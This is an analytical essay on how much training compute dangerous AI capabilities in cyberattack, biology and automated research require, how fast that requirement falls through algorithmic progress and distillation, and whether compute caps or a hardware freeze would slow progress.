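The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber. That is at the long end of AISI's range, but the tests differ, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The lag probably means that open models hadn't yet caught up with the jump of April 2026, and AISI had warned that its own results couldn't be used to predict whether they would.

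Older capabilities can still do harm. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

### Biology

There is less evidence on biology. The one randomised trial of laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, used models from mid-2025. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use language models, and the rest had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

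With about 76 people in each group, that means four people succeeded in one and five in the other. These numbers are too small to rule out that AI help doubled or halved the success rate. But the results suggest that the models of mid-2025, some of which took well over 10^25 FLOP to train, didn't make complex laboratory work easy for beginners. The trial didn't test skilled biologists or newer models.

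Specialised models need far less compute. Evo, a model of DNA by researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford, has 7 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion letters of genetic code, which by the same formula is about 10^22 FLOP. In 2025 a team used Evo and a version of its successor to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. The developers had kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, and the team needed a good laboratory and a lot of expertise to build and test its designs. This is some way from a weapon, but it is a real biological capability at about a thousandth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute. That amount is below even the special threshold for biological models in the 2023 executive order.

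### Automated AI research

Most of the evidence on AI's ability to do AI research comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, based on ratings by its own models. Also in September, OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling about once a month by October. Neither company has published how much compute it used to train the models involved.

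METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has measurements that go back further. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later corrected an error that had raised the recent figures by up to a fifth, but this hardly affects the comparison. GPT-5 can do tasks about sixty times as long as GPT-4 can, though Epoch AI estimates that it used about three times as much training compute.

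The best result since then is at least 16 hours, for Mythos Preview, the longest time METR trusts its current tasks to measure. Again there is no figure for compute. DeepSeek says that in its internal tests of agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), V4-Pro beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approaches Opus 4.5. Before the correction, METR had put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. If DeepSeek's comparison holds up outside the company, about 10^25 FLOP is enough for software tasks that take a person several hours. An AI that can do such tasks is useful to a researcher but still far from able to do research by itself.

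### Why running a model takes so much less

Barnett's contrast between 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training and a few for running reflects how much more computation training takes. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The bigger difference is in the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion, while one attempted attack on AISI's simulated network uses at most 100 million. Training the model therefore took about as much computation as a million attempts that each use all 100 million tokens.

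One attack comes to about 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed could do in under three hours. In practice it would take much longer, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory.

Memory also sets the minimum number of chips. DeepSeek stores most of V4-Pro's parameters in a compact format that takes half a byte each, so the whole model fills about 800 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so ten could barely hold the model, and in practice someone would probably use two eight-chip servers. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, which would fill about 140 GB in the same format and could fit on two H100s.

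A finished model could spread quickly within the company that trained it. At sixteen chips per copy, a cluster of 10,000 chips could hold more than 600 copies of V4-Pro, and each copy can handle many conversations at once.

### Getting more from a model by running it longer

A trained model can perform better without any change to its parameters. A reasoning model can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can try an approach, notice an error and start again. An agent can work on a task for millions of tokens. A user can also run the model many times and keep the best result, provided there's a way to tell which is best. AISI gave models five attempts at each of its shorter tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

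DeepSeek's two V4 models show how far extra reasoning can replace training. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, a quarter of what V4-Pro took. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash gets results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning problems when it is allowed to reason for longer. V4-Flash can generate nearly four times as many tokens as V4-Pro with the same amount of computation. But it has less factual knowledge and trails V4-Pro on the hardest agent tasks.

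Extra running time also stops helping at some point. GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's network with plenty of tokens left. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan, but either way, more time didn't get it through the network.

At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Prices include profit and are sometimes subsidized, so they are only a loose guide to compute. Even so, a single attempt costs little, and an attacker with a few thousand dollars could afford many.

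Long runs also need extra memory, because the model keeps data on everything it has read so far. DeepSeek says that when handling a million tokens of text, V4-Pro uses 10 per cent of the memory its previous model needed for this data, and 27 per cent of the computation per token. Improvements like these let existing chips do more work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6 times.

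### How long until it runs on a gaming card

Epoch AI has measured how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card to match frontier performance. Its latest figure, from August 2025, is 6 to 12 months for Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. For example, OpenAI's o1 answered 75 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly in December 2024. Seven months later EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters that can run on the card, got 74 per cent.

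If the same lag applied to cyberattack, the abilities that alarmed AISI in April 2026 would reach gaming PCs by about April 2027. It would probably take longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer than its figure. Epoch's tests also mostly use short-answer questions or human comparisons of replies, whereas a cyberattack requires a model to follow a plan over many steps, which is where small models do worst. V4-Flash, for example, falls behind the larger model in its family on hard agent tasks, and even V4-Flash is more than four times too big for the card's 32 GB of memory.

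The measurement is also more than a year old and covers only running a model. EXAONE's developers trained it on a much larger machine.

### An upper bound but no lower bound

If a model has already shown a capability, the compute used to train it is an upper bound on what that capability requires. Matching Opus 4.5 on AISI's shorter tasks takes no more than about 10^25 FLOP plus whatever DeepSeek used for later training. For the abilities that put Astra at OpenAI's Critical level, the upper bound is the compute OpenAI used, which isn't public. Barnett's 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs would supply between 3×10^25 and 3×10^26 FLOP if they were H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of peak, but this only indicates the usual scale.

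Past training runs give an upper bound on the computing power needed for a catastrophically dangerous system only if such a system already exists. If Astra or Mythos Preview qualifies, the requirement is no higher than the computing power OpenAI or Anthropic used to train it. If no existing model qualifies, as Barnett assumes, building one with today's methods could take more computing power than any training run so far has used.

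None of this gives a lower bound on the compute that dangerous capabilities require. Developers compete to build the best model they can afford, so they have little reason to look for the smallest training run that would produce a given dangerous capability. A large run shows only how much compute its developer chose to use. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 only about six months later, with what seems to be a small fraction of the compute.

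The limitations of small models don't settle the question either. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from November, has about 0.9 billion parameters and trained on 5.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3×10^22 FLOP, half of what Byrnes thinks a brain does by the age of twenty. Its developers designed it for devices with little memory, and it clearly falls far short of a twenty-year-old's abilities. So current methods don't produce human-like abilities with that much compute, at least in a model that small. Byrnes expects a different method to do so, which tests of language models can't rule out.

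## How fast the compute requirement falls

The compute that a capability requires falls over time because researchers find better training methods and assemble better data. They call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for most of it. They measure it by choosing a fixed level of ability and tracking how much the training compute needed to reach it falls each year. If a capability takes 9×10^24 FLOP one year and 3×10^24 the next, the rate of progress is 3× a year.

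*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less compute. On average, the compute requirement fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Language models are harder to track. Researchers need each model's release date, its training compute and its score on a test that stays useful for years. Companies often keep the compute secret, and models soon get nearly full marks on most tests. The estimates are therefore based on little data, and their central values range from 3× to 60× a year.

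### Three estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual baseline. It fitted a formula to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, relating how well a model predicts text to its size, its training data and its date. The compute needed for a given performance fell roughly 3× a year, halving about every eight months. With updated data, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year. The formula covers pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

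The estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to tell from the data whether compute or methods made their models better. Parker Whitfill of METR has argued that this could make the estimate wrong by a large factor. Anson Ho, the lead author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the criticism may be "devastating".

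Epoch AI's later work, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), covers newer models and includes some post-training. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumes that

score = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the number of points a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. The researchers estimated k from families of models that share similar methods but differ in size, then used it to work out b for every other model. The yearly rise in b was equivalent to a 6× increase in compute, with a range of 2× to 50×.

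Most of that range comes from uncertainty about k. Suppose this year's models score 12 points higher than last year's on the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure from Epoch's data that amounts to about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 12-point gain is equivalent to using 10^(12/15), or about 6×, as much compute. If a tenfold increase added only 10 points, the same gain would be equivalent to about 16×. Epoch estimated k from just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

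Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models dating from March 2023 to September 2025. For each of a series of scores, he took the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to them. On the median line, the compute requirement falls by 16× a year. An average weighted toward the scores with the best data gives 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

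The individual lines vary from 2× a year at one score to 30,000× at another. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took a huge amount of compute to train. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with what Epoch thinks was far less. Nobody improved the methods that much in a week, so Grok 3 was probably an inefficient run. One commenter suspected that a couple of such models accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, he still got an average of 44× and a median of 16×, and the commenter withdrew the point.

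Scher's best guess is that the compute requirement falls 20× a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×. Epoch's researchers had tried nearly the same method and got a median of about 10×, but put it in an appendix because they thought it unreliable. Scher found this odd, since the appendix used more models than their main analysis.

He also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. If that pace held for a year, the training compute needed would fall about 40-fold. However, the newer model costs more to run because it writes many more tokens before it answers.

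Other evidence mostly suggests lower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho infers a rate of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) also lists Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4× and a study of the falling price of running models, which came to around 3× after allowing for cheaper hardware. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is 10×, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×, though he says it could easily change.

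### Catching up with a model that already exists

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much improved methods help developers reach capabilities nobody has had before.

Catching up is probably easier, because a follower knows the goal is possible and may know roughly how the leader got there. It can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, using 3 per cent of BERT's training compute.

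Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, makes progress look faster than it is because researchers normally count only the compute that went into the new model. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train the large model and another 10^24 to train the small one, the compute requirement seems to have fallen a hundredfold. But the two runs together took 1.01×10^26 FLOP, and the second would have failed without the first.

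Epoch tried to exclude distilled models from its main estimate, although developers often don't say which models are distilled. Scher includes them, pointing out that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. Scher's figure is the relevant one for a halt if a dangerous model already exists and people can download it or query it freely. If no dangerous model exists yet, developers have none to distill. Ho notes that a developer whose largest training run used 10^25 FLOP can't use distillation to exceed what that run achieved. A halt that prevented the first dangerous model would therefore also keep everyone else from distilling it, which is the easiest way to make another with little compute.

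Frontier progress could still be fast, but it is hard to measure. Researchers would have to work out how much compute a new capability would have taken with old methods, and nobody runs that experiment because it would cost too much. Hernandez and Brown argue that efficiency often improves faster before anyone reaches a capability than afterwards. For example, matching AlexNet with the methods of 1990 might have taken an astronomical amount of compute. Their 44× figure leaves out the savings between 1990 and 2012 because their measurements began in 2012. The compute needed for a catastrophically dangerous system could likewise be falling quickly, though nobody has yet built such a system to measure against.

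Scher's figure may also overstate catch-up itself. Developers are more likely to have tuned later models to benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also reach high scores partly by running for longer, which reduces the training compute they need but makes each answer more expensive. Scher doesn't think this added expense matters much for catastrophic risk, because running costs are small next to what a serious attacker could pay. He cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

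### Gains that appear only in large runs

The main objection to all these figures is that people with little compute may not be able to use much of the measured progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 3× trend, which implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

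Researchers trained small models, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs (a standard design before 2017) to transformers (the design behind today's language models), reduced it by 7.9×. Adding published estimates for changes the researchers hadn't tested brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

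They think the size of the runs explains most of the rest. LSTMs and transformers both improve with more compute, but transformers improve faster, so the gap widens. In the team's experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to the typical large run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives a saving of 352×. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, which also matters most in large runs, multiplies the saving by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total may be only about 20×, which is less than hardware improves in a decade.

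On this account, part of the yearly trend came from developers using the same few inventions in ever bigger runs. The measured rate therefore depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. The efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers seems to grow by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs as runs get larger, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the team treats that advantage as a constant 2×.

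The experiments were very small. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the results for 2023 depend on extrapolating a curve about 100,000-fold. The team didn't run experiments on data or post-training. Ho also observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. In 2024, Ho and colleagues looked for changes in how steeply performance improves with compute and found them negligible, but he now gives considerable weight to the idea that such changes matter.

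*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the effect could be even larger. It cites two other studies in which the advantage of mixtures of experts grew with the size of the run, reaching 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, it calculates that the compute requirement halves every 13 months for someone whose runs stay at 10^18 FLOP and every 7 months for someone whose runs keep growing.

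Newer experiments also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. The compute needed for a given score on some fairly easy tests fell by 1.57× a year. Better data alone reduced compute needs by 12× over the six years, and better model designs reduced them by 3.7×. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models most, since large models have the capacity to absorb a lot of poor text. If so, some progress favours people with little compute. The experiments left out post-training and synthetic data (text written by other models), both of which a small developer could use.

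Cunningham and colleagues report a faster fall for a modest capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5× a year.

The objection is weaker against Scher's estimate. Each of his lines shows compute falling while the score stays roughly the same, so ever-larger runs can't explain why the lines are steep. Distillation, benchmark tuning and longer running times are better explanations for his high figure.

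Gundlach's results are compatible with a sudden fall in the compute needed for the most demanding capabilities. A design that makes better use of scale saves the most compute on whatever used to take the largest training runs. The results suggest that such designs are rare, so the requirement might fall slowly for years and then drop a long way at once.

### From 5×10^26 FLOP to one gaming card

Suppose that a capability first took 5×10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The time until it takes some smaller amount is

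years = log(5×10^26 ÷ smaller amount) ÷ log(yearly rate)

The table applies this to two smaller amounts. One is 10^24 FLOP, the limit above which MIRI's proposed international agreement would prohibit training runs. The other is 2.6×10^21 FLOP, which an RTX 4090, the gaming card from Byrnes's estimate, could do in a year at full speed.

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Years to 10^24 FLOP | Years to one RTX 4090 running for a year |
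|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale rate, as Cunningham and colleagues report it | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| 16× | Scher, median | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 60× | Scher, weighted average | 1.5 | 3.0 |

MIRI used the 3× estimate when it explained its limit, but noted that newer data seemed to show a much faster fall. If the requirement fell 3× a year, a system that initially took 5×10^26 FLOP would stay above the limit for more than five years. At 60× a year, it would drop below the limit in about eighteen months.

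The last column understates the wait, because the card wouldn't run at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, the wait would be about ten months longer if the compute requirement falls 3× a year, and about three months longer if it falls 60× a year. The model would also have to fit in the card's 24 GB of memory during training.

A bigger problem is that the table extends the trends far beyond the data. Getting from 5×10^26 FLOP to what one card can do in a year takes a 190,000-fold reduction. Scher's data span two and a half years, and many of his trend lines cover less than one year. His fastest rate, 60× a year, can't last long. Ten years at that rate would bring 5×10^26 FLOP down to less than 10^9, which the card could do in about ten microseconds and which is too little to train a useful language model.

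The starting figure may be misleading too. On Epoch's estimates, the requirement fell faster between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 than in any row of the table, but that is probably due more to waste in Grok 4's training than to half a year's progress. After a wasteful first run, the requirement can fall very quickly and then level off once later developers have removed the waste.

Progress could also slow because the data runs out. Patel and Han point out that most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same web archive, and that selecting more carefully can only help so much. But they also report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt that AI systems could make many of these improvements by trial and error, filtering the data in different ways and checking the results. Automated research might then speed this work up a good deal.

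### A sudden drop

A new kind of AI might need so much less compute that the yearly rates would no longer be a useful guide. Barnett lists this possibility separately from ordinary progress and calls it more speculative, though he sees a spectrum between the two. He rates both as almost impossible to reverse, since governments can't make people forget a method.

Past breakthroughs have saved much less compute than the drop to a gaming card would. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer, introduced in 2017, cut the compute needed for that year's large training runs by a factor of about 77. They also cite an estimate that reasoning models were worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost much more to run. Byrnes expects a future paradigm to train on roughly 2×10^22 FLOP, which is 25,000 times less than Epoch's figure for Grok 4.

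People who expect a drop that large sometimes point to very small networks that solve reasoning puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, described one in October 2025. Her Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters, compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion, and repeatedly revises its answer. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of working out rules from a few coloured grids, it solved 45 per cent of the puzzles, more than several large language models of the time.

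But the network can only do the kinds of puzzle it trained on. It can't read a scientific paper or write a program, and it solved 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the same test. Chess programs had already shown that a narrow skill can take very little computation. The new result extends this to a kind of puzzle that people had thought needed more general reasoning. The network still has almost none of the knowledge that a scientist or hacker uses, and nobody has shown that the same method works for tasks that need that knowledge.

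## Whether limits on compute slow the search for cheaper methods

Researchers made the progress described in the last section while their supply of chips was growing, and a halt would stop that growth. If they need large experiments to find better methods, a cap on hardware slows that search as well as the growth of training runs, so the cap works for longer. If they can find better methods on a few machines, the compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling until someone can train one under the cap.

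### What past inventions took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to invent the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. From the technical reports on these models and three predecessors, he listed 36 innovations used in pre-training. Some change the model's design or the way it learns. Others prepare the data, save time by using less precise numbers, or spread the work over many chips. For each innovation, Barnett read the original paper and estimated the total FLOP of the experiments it describes and the speed of the hardware.

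The transformer was one of the entries that took the least compute to develop. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight GPUs, and the experiments in their 2017 paper used 4×10^19 FLOP in total. A single H100 at full speed could do that in about eleven hours. The entry that took the most compute, a 2024 method for training models to predict several tokens at once, used 3.9×10^23 FLOP, more than all of GPT-3's training.

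Nine of the 36 took negligible computation. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so checking that the results are as good doesn't require training a whole model. They may still need a lot of chips for a short time. For example, one method for splitting a training run across GPUs was tested on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various caps. The first and last rows below are his results, and the middle two are counts from his list.

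| Cap | Innovations that fit under it |
|---|---|
| Total FLOP used to train GPT-2 | about half |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP | all 36 |
| Hardware as fast as 8 H100s | about half |

So the 10^24 FLOP limit on training runs in MIRI's proposed agreement wouldn't have prevented any of these inventions. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight. He adds that American export controls on chips probably don't slow it much in rival countries either.

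Barnett counts all innovations equally, so half of them may not account for half of the progress. The transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the gain up to 2023, would have been allowed under every cap in the table. The rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, their second-largest source of gain, took about 10^23 FLOP and would have exceeded the two tighter FLOP caps.

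The hardware result is weaker than the FLOP result because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. The missing figures include those for ten of the twelve innovations that took more than 10^22 FLOP. However, a hardware cap may only delay an invention. Eight H100s at full speed could perform 10^22 FLOP in two weeks, and could complete even the innovation that took the most FLOP in a year and a half.

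His estimates could be too low or too high. They leave out failed experiments, post-training and everything the closed laboratories keep secret, and often the later work needed to show that a method still helps in large models. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could use less by running smaller experiments and stopping the unpromising ones sooner.

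Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of computation, the FLOP used in development grew about 2.5× a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might start to slow progress. The trend is hard to interpret. Researchers may have already made the discoveries that need little compute, or they may use more compute simply because they have it.

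Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 per cent to experiments, and they cite similar estimates for Chinese companies. Companies presumably think the experiments are worth the money, but we can't infer from this how much progress they would lose if they ran a tenth as many.

### Freezing compute in 2027 or in 2029

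In March 2026 a member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model to estimate the effect of a freeze on compute. This was in a discussion of Senator Sanders's data-centre moratorium, under a post by Adam Scholl, a researcher at Missing Measures. One participant had guessed that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware, so AI would advance at about a quarter of its current speed without more hardware.

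The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding, a milestone called the automated coder. It also predicts when AI will reach superintelligence, meaning that it is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. In the freeze, companies keep the chips they have, but the compute they use for training and experiments stops growing. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, the results were:

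| Growth in compute | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |

The forecaster then worked through a simplified version by hand, to see where the 2027 result came from:

1. Ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. The project based this figure on interviews and surveys. Experiment compute grows two- to threefold a year, which raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55.
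2. A hundred times as many people writing code gives about twice the research effort, which the forecaster raised to three times to allow for other kinds of research work. Staff numbers grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, which raises research effort by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2.
3. With middling values of 1.4 and 1.15, compute accounts for log(1.4) ÷ (log(1.4) + log(1.15)), or about 70 per cent, of the growth in research effort. A freeze leaves the other 30 per cent.
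4. Algorithmic progress therefore slows towards 30 per cent of its normal rate. This happens gradually, and over the first twelve years the rate averages about half of normal.
5. Training runs stop growing too. If bigger runs and better methods contribute about equally to progress, losing the first and half of the second leaves a quarter.

That matches both the participant's guess and the model, in which the roughly three years from 2027 to the automated coder turn into twelve.

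The date of the freeze matters because researchers keep the chips they already have and lose only later growth. Suppose their compute would have tripled every year. After one year of a freeze, they have a third of the compute they would have had, and by the rule in step 1 their research effort is about 65 per cent of what it would have been. After three years, they have a twenty-seventh of the compute and 27 per cent of the research effort they would have had.

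In the model, the automated coder is only about fourteen months away at the start of 2029, so researchers finish most of the remaining work before the freeze slows them much. They also start the freeze with more chips, since two more years of growth at two- to threefold a year would give them four to nine times the experiment compute they had at the start of 2027. A freeze in 2027 therefore delays the automated coder by about nine years, compared with about one year for a freeze in 2029.

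These dates are much less certain than they look. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing just one of the AI Futures model's 33 parameters could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That is a bigger shift than the 2027 freeze produces, and the parameter concerns how quickly AI systems become able to do longer tasks, not hardware. The gap between an early and a late freeze is probably more reliable than any of the dates, because it follows from compute growing exponentially.

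The hand calculation also ignores AI's own contribution to research. As AI systems do more of the work, labour matters more and the freeze slows progress less. But faster coding also leaves more ideas untested for lack of chips, and in the full model coding labour alone can never raise research effort more than 15-fold. The forecaster thought these effects might roughly cancel out. The 15-fold ceiling is little more than a guess, since the project's 90 per cent range for it runs from 2 to 201.

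A ban on building data centres wouldn't produce the freeze assumed in the calculation, because companies could move existing chips from serving customers to experiments. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes a similar point about training runs, which a company could keep expanding fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips, even if its total stock grew more slowly. It couldn't do this forever, but the 2029 freeze delays the automated coder by only about a year, and a company with chips to move might cancel out much of that delay.

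Two other participants doubted that hardware mattered so much. One believed that existing chips were enough to produce AI far beyond human ability in most respects, and that ending chip production worldwide would make the wait 1.3 to 3 times longer. The other thought that copying the brain's cortex would be enough and wouldn't require more compute. A third, by contrast, argued that language models lack some part of intelligence, and that only making the models larger has compensated for this so far. This participant thought that once researchers had the right method, they could probably run it in one data centre, but that finding it without ever-larger models to study would be guesswork.

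A simpler model makes progress depend even more heavily on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute is the only thing that limits the search for better methods, so if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can do also grows half as fast. They then apply OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which its compute keeps growing, but more slowly after about 2028. In the resulting projection, AI that completes month-long tasks 50 per cent of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

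As evidence, Whitfill and colleagues show that within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the length of the tasks a model can handle rises regularly with its size. This supports the part of their theoretical model about training compute, but it provides little evidence on whether experiments drive the discovery of methods, since all the models in a family use the same methods. In an appendix, they let human labour contribute as well, and the delay is smaller if that labour keeps growing while growth in compute slows.

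### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

These models differ on how well people, or AI systems doing people's work, can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity of 2, a company would use four times as much compute per researcher, because each input can easily replace the other. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would use only about 1.4 times as much. The two inputs are called substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

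The difference becomes very large when one input is scarce. The table uses the standard formula and weights labour and compute equally.

| Elasticity | Research effort if labour grows 100-fold and compute is fixed | Labour needed to offset a 90 per cent cut in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2.8 times |

If the true figure is 0.5, a tight cap on hardware slows research no matter how many capable people or machines work on it. If it is 2, a developer can avoid most of the slowdown by hiring more researchers.

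In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, GPU rental prices and training compute, then checked how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.

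They then tried a second version that counted experiments near the size of the best models instead of measuring total compute. As the best models get larger, experiments have to get larger too to show what works at that scale, so researchers may need a number of these experiments rather than an amount of compute. Each one has become more expensive over time, even though each FLOP has become cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

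The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second version, because a fixed share means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first version is sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

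Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They think it isn't obvious how human researchers, AI and experiments combine to produce better methods, because this depends on how much extra intelligence helps and how AI differs from people.

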